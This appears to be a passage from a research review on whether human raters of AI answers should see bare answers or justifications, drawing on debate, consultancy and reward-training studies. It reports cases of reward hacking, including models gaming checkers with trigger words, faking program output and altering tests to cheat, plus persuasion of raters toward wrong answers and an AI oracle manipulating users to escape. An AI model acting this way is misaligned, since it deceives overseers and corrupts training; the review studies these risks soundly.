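| Wrong after ("not useful") | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Right before and after ("unsure") | 47.2% | 29.9% |

These figures make the justifications look less helpful than they were. The "unsure" cases had no mistake to correct, and "not useful" combines people who stayed wrong with people who gave up a right answer after reading the text. If everyone in the "not useful" group was wrong at first, people corrected 34% of their initial mistakes on the yes-or-no questions and 22% on the science questions after reading the justifications. If some of that group were right at first, the corrected share was higher. However, some people may have corrected themselves only because they had a second try.

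Useful justifications tended to be concise and to supply information that the question didn't contain, though no single property predicted usefulness well. When asked whether the economist Alan Greenspan had lived through at least thirteen presidencies, the model listed the presidents, so readers only had to count. When asked whether gorillas fight with pandas, it wrote that gorillas are native to Africa and pandas to China, but people had already answered correctly, so this added nothing that the experiment could detect. When asked whether the gods Apollo and Baldur share similar interests, it wrote that one is the god of the sun and the arts and the other the god of light and peace. Readers had to make the connection themselves, and they still got it wrong.

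The more accurate model did not write more helpful justifications. T5-Large, a small model from Google, got 67% of the yes-or-no questions right, and GPT-3 got 60%. But GPT-3's justifications were useful in 20% of cases and left people wrong in 26%, while T5-Large's were useful in 15% and left people wrong in 44%. These models are old, and current ones presumably write better justifications, so the percentages are out of date. Even so, a more accurate model may well still be no better at helping people see the right answer, since training a model to answer correctly doesn't directly reward it for explaining well.

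One of the justifications that counted as useful is badly wrong. Asked whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, the model wrote that the movement began in the late 1600s, when it actually began in the early twentieth century, and that Capone was born in 1888, when he was born in 1899. These false dates led people to switch from the wrong answer to the right one, which counts as a success under a measure that considers only final answers.

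### Right answers with faulty steps

Models also reach right answers through bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happened on primary-school maths problems under different kinds of training. One model learned from its own solutions whenever they ended in the right number, regardless of the steps. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Annotators then checked the steps for mistakes in 200 correctly answered problems per model. The researchers also used a reward model to choose the best of 96 attempts at each problem.

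| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Final answers only, reward model chooses | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Human-written solutions, reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |

The first two models got the right answer about equally often, but 15% of the first model's solutions combined a right answer with a faulty step, compared with 9% of the second's. Someone who saw only the answers would have judged the models nearly identical.

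The ranges in brackets show how uncertain the last column is. The low figure counts only mistakes that both annotators marked, and the high figure counts mistakes that either marked. The annotators often disagreed even though they had a reference solution and the problems were meant for children, so raters who can see the reasoning won't necessarily find what is wrong with it.

One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12, which is right. A rater asked only whether 12 is correct should approve it, so missing the nonsense is not an error in h or f. But a student would learn nothing from that sentence, and rewarding the answer also reinforces whatever the model wrote before it.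 How much this matters depends partly on whether the bad sentence affected the result, because the model may have multiplied for a sound reason and described it badly.

Judging only answers does less damage if the reward model can still read the steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right, but let it see the full solution. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they used such a reward model to train the language model that had never learned from human-written solutions, faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

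This suggests that developers could hide the reasoning from raters but still show it to the reward model. However, the labels came from an answer key, and raters who reject surprising answers would pass that bias on to the reward model. Uesato and colleagues also warn that maths may be an unusually favourable case, because bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, bad behaviour can earn a good rating, for example when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

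*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) made a comparison closer to the choice between bare and justified answers. It trained small reward models on the same solutions to harder maths problems, using three kinds of label: a judgement of each step, a single verdict on the whole solution, and a check of the final answer against the key. A larger reward model, rather than people, supplied the first two kinds. Labels for each step worked best with every amount of data, but a single verdict from a judge that had read the steps also worked noticeably better than a check of the final answer. Lightman and colleagues say the main weakness of that check is that it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, though they think their problems may exaggerate this.

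Later work has largely accepted the case for judging individual steps and tried to make doing so cheaper. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) lists one advantage of judging steps as the ability to correct a model that goes wrong midway but still reaches the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) calls labelling the steps non-trivial. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, human experts are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a model continue from a given step many times and score the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This removes the human annotator but brings back part of the original problem, because a wrong step can still score well. Continuations from the sentence about two days in a day, for example, would probably still arrive at 12.

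### Where a bare answer leaves raters guessing

Raters who see only an answer judge it with close to chance accuracy when they neither know the subject nor can quickly test the answer. Palod and colleagues' participants were in this position when they saw only the answer to an exam problem they couldn't solve. But anyone who thinks to add up the prices in the bat-and-ball puzzle can check the answer without knowing how the model found it.

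Time pressure can have the same effect on people who could have solved the problem. In Claidière and colleagues' group experiment, students had 20 seconds for their first answer to the Paul and Linda puzzle, and 27% got it right, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. A rater in that position who sees an answer without its reasoning has only a guess to compare it with.

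On questions that mislead most people in the same direction, raters who see answers without the reasoning do worse than chance. Adding more raters makes the majority vote even less accurate, because it cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones. If 13% of raters approve the correct answer and 81% approve the misconception, a majority vote will almost always favour the misconception.

Bare answers are useless when a rater must judge whether the reasoning is sound, as with a proof or a worked solution for a student. If two solutions both end in 12, they look identical without their steps, and even an expert cannot say which one is valid. Restoring the steps helps only if a rater with limited time and skill can follow them well enough to find the bad step.

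## Does showing both sides, or showing the reasoning later, work better than hiding it?

Showing judges arguments for both sides usually worked better than showing them arguments for one. It also worked better than showing no arguments when judges couldn't easily access the evidence themselves, but not when they could search the source. Slowing people down before they used an AI's advice made them accept wrong advice less often, though sometimes they also accepted correct advice less often. Both approaches are meant to reduce a justification's influence while keeping the information in it.

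### One adviser or two

Researchers test whether showing both sides helps by comparing consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and a judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They hoped that telling a lie would be harder than refuting one, so that an adviser who lied would lose to a skilled opponent.

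*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. That includes a rater who reads an answer with an argument for it, although the model usually hasn't been told to defend a wrong answer.

Consultancy gives both approval rates directly, as the share of correct advisers whom judges believe (h) and the share of wrong advisers whom they believe (f). In a debate, the two rates always add up to 100%, because the wrong answer wins whenever the right one loses. If judges pick the right answer 80% of the time, h is 80% and f is 20%. A tendency to believe whatever they read doesn't help or hurt judges in a debate, since they read a case for each side.

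### Six experiments with human judges

Four of the experiments used questions about the QuALITY stories, which Wen and colleagues later used to train their question-answering models. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a correct and an incorrect answer and to support each with short extracts from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the whole story open. Neither argument replied to the other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per verdict.

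*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the story from the judge, who saw only the arguments and short quotations marked as genuine. The advisers were people, mostly competitive student debaters. Judges could ask for as many rounds as they liked, but extra rounds slightly lowered their score. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the story and verified the quotations, but used language models as advisers.

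The other two experiments used claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that cited reference sources, and participants could question them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. In both experiments, people gave a verdict before they saw any argument, and that verdict serves as the baseline.

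| Experiment | Evidence besides the arguments | Limit | No arguments | One side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | Whole story, extracts | 90 seconds | 73% | – | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Whole story, extracts | 5 minutes | 81% | – | 78% |
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations | Judge's choice | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 3 rounds, 900 words | 60% | 78% | 88% |
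| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources | 3 rounds, about 11 minutes | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | None | 3 turns of up to 100 words | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

The figures are the share of correct verdicts. The first row covers only questions whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers, roughly half of the total. The second row excludes abstentions. Michael and colleagues had no group without arguments, but their judges began close to 50:50 in 91% of debates.

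Debate beat consultancy in all four experiments that compared them. In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest consultants won 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if half of the consultants were honest, the honest ones must have won about 88% of the time. Adding an opponent therefore cut the acceptance of wrong answers (f) from 40% to 16% and lowered the acceptance of right answers (h) only from about 88% to 84%. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opponent in a debate can quote.

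The newest experiment gives weaker support for showing both sides than its main result suggests. In Carro and colleagues' debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while in their consultancies it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance.

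### Why arguments helped some judges and not others

The most obvious difference is whether the judges had the story. Judges who could search it got most answers right without any arguments, and reading two arguments took time they could have spent searching. Judges who didn't have the story had almost nothing to go on without the arguments. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a single adviser raised their accuracy from 60% to 78%, even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time. A rater in that position would lose a lot if a developer hid the reasoning.

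The benefit of debate probably depends on the advisers knowing something the judge can't readily find out, since debate also helped with COVID-19 claims, where no text was hidden. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used language models as judges instead of people. Debate beat having the judge answer alone when the advisers had a text that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

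The second difference is that, of the studies in the table, only Parrish and colleagues' separated the effect of quotations from that of the arguments about them. In their 90-second experiment, quotations raised accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, and adding arguments lowered it to 71.7%. Workers who reported reading the arguments did no better than those who reported ignoring them. Khan and colleagues' baseline group saw neither quotations nor arguments, so we can't tell how much of the rise in accuracy from 60% to 88% came from the quotations. A developer who worries about persuasive prose could try showing raters only the best quotation for each side.

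The quotations need to be genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that if the judge has no way to verify them, an adviser defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right. Many of the answers that companies pay people to rate come with no verified quotations.

The third difference is how well the advisers lie. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human advisers with GPT-4, debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers and fooled judges in only 13% of its dishonest consultancies, so an opponent had little to correct. It was also bad at finding useful quotations, which would have made it a poor opponent anyway.

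A consultancy in which the adviser is wrong half the time is also a harsher test than ordinary rating. If a model were right 90% of the time and judges responded to it as they did to the human consultants, accepting 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the judges would be correct 85% of the time, about as often as in a debate. (They would be correct 90% of the time if they accepted every answer.) But training would still reward the arguments that got wrong answers accepted.

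Two studies come closer to ordinary rating. Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers that chose which answer to argue for, and their AI judges were convinced by the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy. One side in those debates still had to defend a wrong answer, because the two sides had to differ. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes that requirement by making the second adviser a critic of the answer. It tests the question that matters most for training, which is whether a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answer a better reward label after a debate than after a consultancy or after seeing the answer alone. According to its title, debate helps.

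### Does the opponent have to answer back?

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested whether two separate one-sided arguments help an AI judge as much as a full debate, which takes more resources to run. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time after reading one consultant's argument, 82.2% after reading arguments from two consultants who never responded to each other, and 82.5% after reading a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the gain came from having a case for each answer, though the exchange seems to have helped on harder questions.

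Advisers who disagree may help judges more by working together than by debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked together to find out why they disagreed, and judges reached better verdicts than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The weakest judges benefited most consistently.

The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study did equally well whether they questioned the debaters or only read a finished transcript. A company could therefore generate debates in advance and give them to raters as text, which fits existing rating work much better than live questioning.

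The result most relevant to RLHF again comes from AI judges. Khan and colleagues had each adviser produce several arguments and used another model to pick the one most likely to persuade. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, but judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because selection helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. Training on approval also makes arguments more persuasive, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so this result is a reason to expect such training to harm judges' accuracy less with debate than with one-sided justifications. But picking the best of several arguments optimizes for persuasion much less strongly than training a model on millions of judgments, and a trained debater might find tricks that selection wouldn't.

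One model writing both sides is a cheaper imitation, but in Si and colleagues' fact-checking study it hardly improved people's discrimination.

### Making people think before they read

The second approach changes when people see the advice. "Cognitive forcing functions" are features that make people think before they can rely on an AI, for instance by asking for their own answer first or making them wait for the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such features significantly reduced overreliance compared with just showing the recommendation and an explanation.

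However, there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A company can probably tolerate less trust and liking from paid raters than from customers. The features mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. Raters who are hurrying through a batch to get paid may not behave like them.

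Reducing overreliance helps only if people don't also reject correct advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They had 400 people answer two difficult LSAT questions, then showed them advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time and let them answer again. One group saw the advice with its usual explanation. A second group also saw a reminder to verify the information. For a third, the words the model had generated with low confidence were highlighted in red and pink. The fourth saw the explanation without the recommended answer and had to work out which option it supported.

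The table includes only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. The share of people who switched to correct advice is h, and the share who switched to wrong advice is f.

| What people saw | h | f | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
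| Explanation without the answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.06 |

Highlighting and hiding the answer both lowered f significantly. They also lowered h, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of h to f, which is Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance (p = 0.04). It's surprising that the reminder, a single static sentence, did best, and I would not rely much on a result from two questions. In a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar, nothing improved that ratio. Bo and colleagues also expect people to learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

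In the last row, people saw the reasoning but not the conclusion, the reverse of a bare answer. This made them spend significantly longer on the advice. Someone who has to work out what an argument supports can't simply accept its conclusion, but may give up on a good argument if it takes too much effort to follow.

Everyone in this experiment, including the comparison group, answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of answering first. It does show that answering first offers limited protection. When people received wrong advice that contradicted their answer, along with an ordinary explanation, more than half switched to the advised answer. On average, people's confidence also rose more when they chose wrongly about whether to follow the advice than when they chose correctly.

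A record of the first answer is useful even if it doesn't protect anyone. GPQA, a set of 448 very hard science questions, is an example. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right after more than half an hour with the web. Specialists in the relevant field got 65% right unaided, or 74% after discounting items based on their own later judgment. If the developers had kept only the 74% figure, nobody could tell how much hindsight had raised it.

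### Rating the same answer twice

Raters can keep the same kind of record. In a two-stage rating, they first judge the answer alone, and the system saves that verdict. They then read the justification and judge the answer again. When the developer already knows the correct answer, changes between the two verdicts show whether the justification made raters more or less accurate.

Rahman and colleagues ran consultancies that come close to this and provide real figures. Judges gave a verdict on each claim, heard one adviser argue that it was true or false, and then gave a second verdict. A judge "agreed" at first if their first verdict matched the position the adviser then defended. I calculated the counts from the published percentages.

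| Adviser's position | First verdict | Sessions | Agreed after the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agreed | 135 | 121 (90%) |
| Correct | Disagreed | 83 | 62 (75%) |
| Wrong | Agreed | 90 | 73 (81%) |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 140 | 71 (51%) |

Accuracy fell slightly because there were 85 harmful changes and 79 useful ones. The harmful changes were the 14 people in the first row who abandoned a correct position and the 71 in the fourth who accepted a wrong one. The useful changes were the 62 in the second row who adopted a correct position and the 17 in the third who dropped a wrong one.

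Adding up the rows shows that agreement with correct positions (h) rose from 62% to 84%, and agreement with wrong ones (f) from 39% to 63%. People's ability to tell correct positions from wrong ones (d′) barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.67, while their response criterion (c) fell from about zero to −0.66, so the advisers mostly made them more willing to agree. After debates on the same kind of claim, h was 70% and f was 30%.

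Comparing approval rates before and after the arguments is safer than looking only at the people who changed their minds. Among those who disagreed at first, 75% switched when the adviser was right and 51% when the adviser was wrong. Some gap would be expected even if the arguments were uninformative, because people who reject a correct answer tend to be less sure of themselves than people who reject a wrong one, and so are easier to sway. If the arguments had only shifted everyone's cutoff for approval, the bell-curve model behind d′ predicts switching rates of about 55% and 41%.

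The same calculation gives different results for different groups of raters. For judges with mainstream views, f rose from 36% to 71% and d′ fell from about 0.7 to 0.5. For sceptics, f rose only from 42% to 53% and d′ rose from about 0.5 to 0.8. The exact values are uncertain because each group had only about 220 sessions. Still, a developer who pooled the two groups would miss that consultancy had hurt one and apparently helped the other.

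A two-stage rating could mismeasure the justification's influence in three ways. People sometimes change their verdict just because someone asks them twice, so a comparison group should give a second verdict without reading anything new. Raters may also give two different verdicts to be sure of earning something, as Bo and colleagues suspect some participants did in their study, which rewarded both answers. Paying for only one verdict, chosen at random, would remove that incentive. Finally, a rater who has committed to a first verdict may defend it, as advice-takers often do, which would make the justification look less influential than it would be for someone who hadn't yet given a verdict.

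Nobody knows the correct answer to ordinary items, so the developer can't tell whether a rater who changed their verdict learned something or gave in. The developer has to mix in enough items with known answers to estimate how often each happens, and hope that the arguments on those items resemble the rest. Rahman, Carro and Bo and their colleagues all collected verdicts before and after, but they did so to study how people change their minds. None of them trained a reward model on either set of verdicts, so we can't tell from their experiments which set would make the better training signal.

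## How can one decide between bare and justified answers for a given rating task?

A developer can weigh the correct answers that raters approve because of a justification against the wrong answers they approve because of it. The balance depends on how often the model is right and how much each kind of approval matters. If the ratings also train the model, the developer also has to consider whether the model could get more approval for a wrong answer by changing only the justification.

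### The break-even share of correct answers

Let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct, b the benefit of approving a correct answer and k the cost of approving a wrong one. Rejecting an answer counts as zero. If raters approve a share h of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, the average value of a verdict is:

value = p × b × h − (1 − p) × k × f

A justification changes h and f but not p, b or k, as long as the model itself stays the same. Showing it therefore pays when:

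p × b × (change in h) > (1 − p) × k × (change in f)

If the justification raises both rates, it pays once p is above a break-even share:

break-even p = k × (change in f) / (b × (change in h) + k × (change in f))

A justification that raises h (acceptance of right answers) and lowers f (acceptance of wrong answers) is better than a bare answer at every p (the share of the model's answers that are right). In the study by Palod and colleagues, every justification except the post-hoc argument did this. The post-hoc argument raised h by 13.6 points and f by 3.8. With equal stakes (b = k), the break-even p is 3.8 / (13.6 + 3.8), or about 0.22, so bare answers would be better only if the model were right less than 22% of the time.

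The table applies the same formula to the explanations Kim and colleagues tested on factual questions, and to an imagined case where training has made post-hoc arguments more persuasive.

| Justification | Change in h | Change in f | Break-even p if k = b | Break-even p if k = 5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc argument, exam problems | +13.6 | +3.8 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Explanation, factual questions, no sources | +11.0 | +4.6 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
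| Explanation, factual questions, sources linked | +6.5 | +8.7 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Post-hoc argument after training (illustration) | +13.6 | +27.8 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The last row is a hypothetical calculation, not a finding. It raises f by 24 points, the increase in one of Wen and colleagues' training runs, and assumes that h stays fixed and that training doesn't affect approval of bare answers. It combines two studies with different tasks and raters, and Chandna and colleagues give good reasons to think the 24-point increase is inflated.

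The first row is also uncertain. The precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report for the same verdicts imply slightly different changes, 14.1 and 5.1 points, which would put the break-even share at 0.27. Sampling error matters more, because each change has a standard error of about 7 points. If both changes were one standard error less favourable to the argument, the break-even share would be 0.62. If both were one standard error more favourable, f would fall and the argument would be worth showing at every p.

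The formula also only ranks the two formats, and it's possible that neither is worth using. Suppose 22 of 100 answers are correct. Palod and colleagues' raters, seeing only the answers, would approve about 13 correct ones and 42 wrong ones. If approving a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, a developer would do better to reject everything. When most answers are correct, approving everything is better than rejecting everything. Verdicts on post-hoc arguments beat both policies only if p is between about 0.44 and 0.62, and verdicts on bare answers only if p is between about 0.47 and 0.54. Post-hoc arguments are the better format throughout both ranges. If approving a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the range for post-hoc arguments rises to 0.80 to 0.89.

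In the illustration, raters approve 82% of wrong answers and 74% of correct ones, so either approving everything or rejecting everything does at least as well as following their verdicts, whatever the share p of correct answers. Justified answers do better than bare ones when p is above 0.67, but only because raters approve more of them and most answers are correct.

### When the verdicts become a reward

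Approving everything can be a sensible way to filter answers, but it is useless for training because the model gets the same reward whatever it does. If approval gives a reward of 1 and rejection gives 0, correct answers get h on average and wrong answers get f, so the model gains h − f by being correct. In Palod and colleagues' study, this gap was 6.2 points for bare answers and 16.0 for answers with post-hoc arguments.

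A justification widens the gap whenever it raises h by more than it raises f, regardless of p. The break-even rule reduces to the same condition when the stakes are equal and half the answers are correct.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this gap affects learning. They studied a training method in which a model writes several answers to one question and learns to produce more of those that score above the group's average. In the notation used here, their result is:

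rate of change of p = η × (h − f) / σ × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other factors can't be negative, so the sign of h − f determines whether the model gets better or worse. If p is zero, nothing changes, because the model never produces a correct answer to reward. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards, and learning turned into decline at about h = f, as predicted.

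As long as h is above f, the theory predicts that rating errors slow training but don't change where it ends. In practice, the two kinds of error weren't equally harmful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, compares two of Rad and colleagues' runs with the same 30-point gap. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were approvals of wrong ones, against 20.8 with no errors. That is some reason to set k above b when the ratings will train a model.

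The gap can also be negative. In Wen and colleagues' run with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than right after training. If half of the answers were correct, the raters' error rates imply a gap of about +14 points before training and −17 after it. Nobody trained a model on those verdicts, but in theory doing so would have made the model less accurate. The gap in the illustration is −8, so training would favour wrong answers even at a p where showing the argument is the better choice under the break-even rule.

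### A second way to earn approval

Rad and colleagues assume that the model can't influence grading errors. A justification makes that assumption doubtful, because approval then depends on how the justification is worded as well as on the answer. A model that can't solve a problem can still try different wordings, and training will reinforce the ones that raters approve. As the model finds more persuasive wordings, f rises, so it is no longer a fixed property of the raters.

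Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using automatic checkers on sums of decimal numbers. Moderate random errors by the checker only delayed learning. They then made the checker approve any output that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct working, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote something resembling a program, made up the program's output and ended with almost no correct answers. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker.

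Egashira and colleagues also found that a model could collapse even when the checker approved very few wrong answers at the start. A low f measured before training can therefore be a poor predictor of what training will do.

Nobody seems to have measured how much reward a model gains from human raters through wording alone. The closest figure in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from a model trained against an automatic judge of reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

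If raters and the reward model see only a bare answer, such as "79.637", neither "Certainly" nor a persuasive argument can increase the reward. But Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that approved numbers close to the right one, and within about 50 training steps it was approving nearly every wrong answer. The checker's exploitable error was in how it judged the answer itself, so hiding the working would not have helped.

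### Limiting what an AI can say

Restricting an AI's output to limit its influence is an older idea than the debate about ratings. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is far more intelligent than its users and would gain most by manipulating them into releasing it from confinement.

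One of their two designs is the low-bandwidth oracle. Its users draw up a list of allowed answers, none of which could lead to the AI's release, and the AI must pick one. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If users need more varied answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that answers that are safe separately may not be safe together. Suppose five bits of information are safe, and users ask two oracles for five bits each of a ten-bit answer. If neither oracle receives its reward until both have replied, each could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer, and users to settle that reward before asking for another answer. Similarly, short answers to related questions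 in a batch of ratings may support each other like the steps of an argument. A developer could avoid this by giving related answers to different raters.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle example differs from ratings in where the reward comes from. Their oracle picks a company from a short list and gets more reward the better that company's shares then perform. The short list limits manipulation, and the share price shows whether the answer was good. Raters who see a bare answer often have no comparable measure to check it against, so a model trained on their approval has an incentive to give the answers they already believe.

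On the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick, the gap would be −68 points if people approved only what they believed. An average over many questions can hide a negative gap like this. If the gap is +40 points on nine questions in ten and −68 on the tenth, the average is +29, which looks good, but training still pushes the model toward the misconception on the tenth question.

A bare answer isn't quite low-bandwidth if the model can write it freely. Gupta and Joshi describe language-model judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon, and training runs that collapsed mostly into empty outputs because the judge accepted them. Human raters would presumably notice such outputs, but a reward model might not. Having the model choose from a fixed list of options prevents them.

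### Three rating tasks

**For a short factual question with a source at hand**, the bare answer is usually the better choice, provided raters also get the source. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the gap was +5.2 points when people saw the answer with links and +3.0 when they also saw an explanation. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the explanation showed no benefit for training. If p is 0.9 and the stakes are equal, the break-even rule still favours the explanation, but this is another case in which approving everything would do better than either format.

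A model that chooses the link or quotation raters see can choose a misleading one, and so regain some of the influence it lost when its argument was hidden. Developers can avoid this by giving raters a fixed reference work or a search tool. They also have to give raters enough time to use it, since most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link.

A non-expert rating a hard mathematics problem needs to see the reasoning. When shown only the answer, Palod and colleagues' participants who said they couldn't solve a problem did no better than guessing, so their ratings would give a model no useful signal. They were still only 51.2% accurate with a post-hoc argument, but between 56.7% and 58.9% accurate with the other three kinds of justification. People who thought they might solve the problem given more time were 61.0% accurate with the post-hoc argument, perhaps because they could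 follow enough of it to check it. These subgroups are small, so the order of the formats could easily change in a larger study.

Showing the model's reasoning again lets its wording influence the rater's verdict, and a non-expert is unlikely to notice when a model starts exploiting this. If an answer key exists, it is safer to compare the final answer with the key and not train on the rater's verdict. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. The checkers also reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of unexpected notation, but these errors are less dangerous in training than accepting wrong answers. For problems without a key, having an expert who can work out the answer independently helps more than any choice of format, and the expert probably doesn't need to see the model's reasoning.

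When the answer is a program, a developer can sensibly remove any accompanying text, such as a paragraph claiming that the code handles every input. But the code itself misled Wen and colleagues' raters, so better tests would lower f more reliably than changing the format.

Existing tests may not be good enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that searched for faulty repairs to real software and found one that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks it tried. Stricter tests written by a language model can make the opposite error and reject correct code. In one set of such tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution, so new tests need to be checked against a program that is known to work. In another study, researchers ran 16 sample programs per task to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half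 of the wrongful approvals.

The model must also be unable to alter the tests. In one experiment where a model could alter them, it cheated in 99.9% of cases and solved 1.2% of the problems.

### What changes as models improve

A better model has a higher p, which by itself favours showing justifications, but its remaining errors may be harder to see. Gupta and Joshi report that an automatic checker without an answer key rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so f was 32% for the weaker model and 83% for the stronger one. The study compared different models rather than following one through training, and f may rise more slowly with human raters.

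Suppose the share of wrong answers that raters approve rose to 83% while the share of answers that are correct rose from 70% to 95%. Out of 100 answers, raters would approve about 4 wrong ones instead of about 10, so users would be better off. But the verdicts would be a worse training reward, because the approval rate for correct answers would exceed the rate for wrong ones by only 17 points even if raters approved every correct answer.

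Stronger models may also argue better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

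That advantage seems to have come from the amount of information. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Across 13 experimental conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When more of their partner's claims were false, people were hardly more likely to feel that it had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

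Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and, in a further experiment, donations to charity. They did not ask anyone to rate whether an answer was correct, so h and f can't be calculated from their results. They also told the AI to persuade, and it could respond to objections, whereas a rater usually reads a fixed text. The experiment is still a reason to test short justifications as a compromise between full arguments and bare answers. It can't show that shortening alone would help, because the researchers limited length and speed together. The AI's effect on opinions had mostly faded at a follow-up five to ten months later, but this does little to reduce the problem for training, which uses the verdict a rater gives straight after reading.

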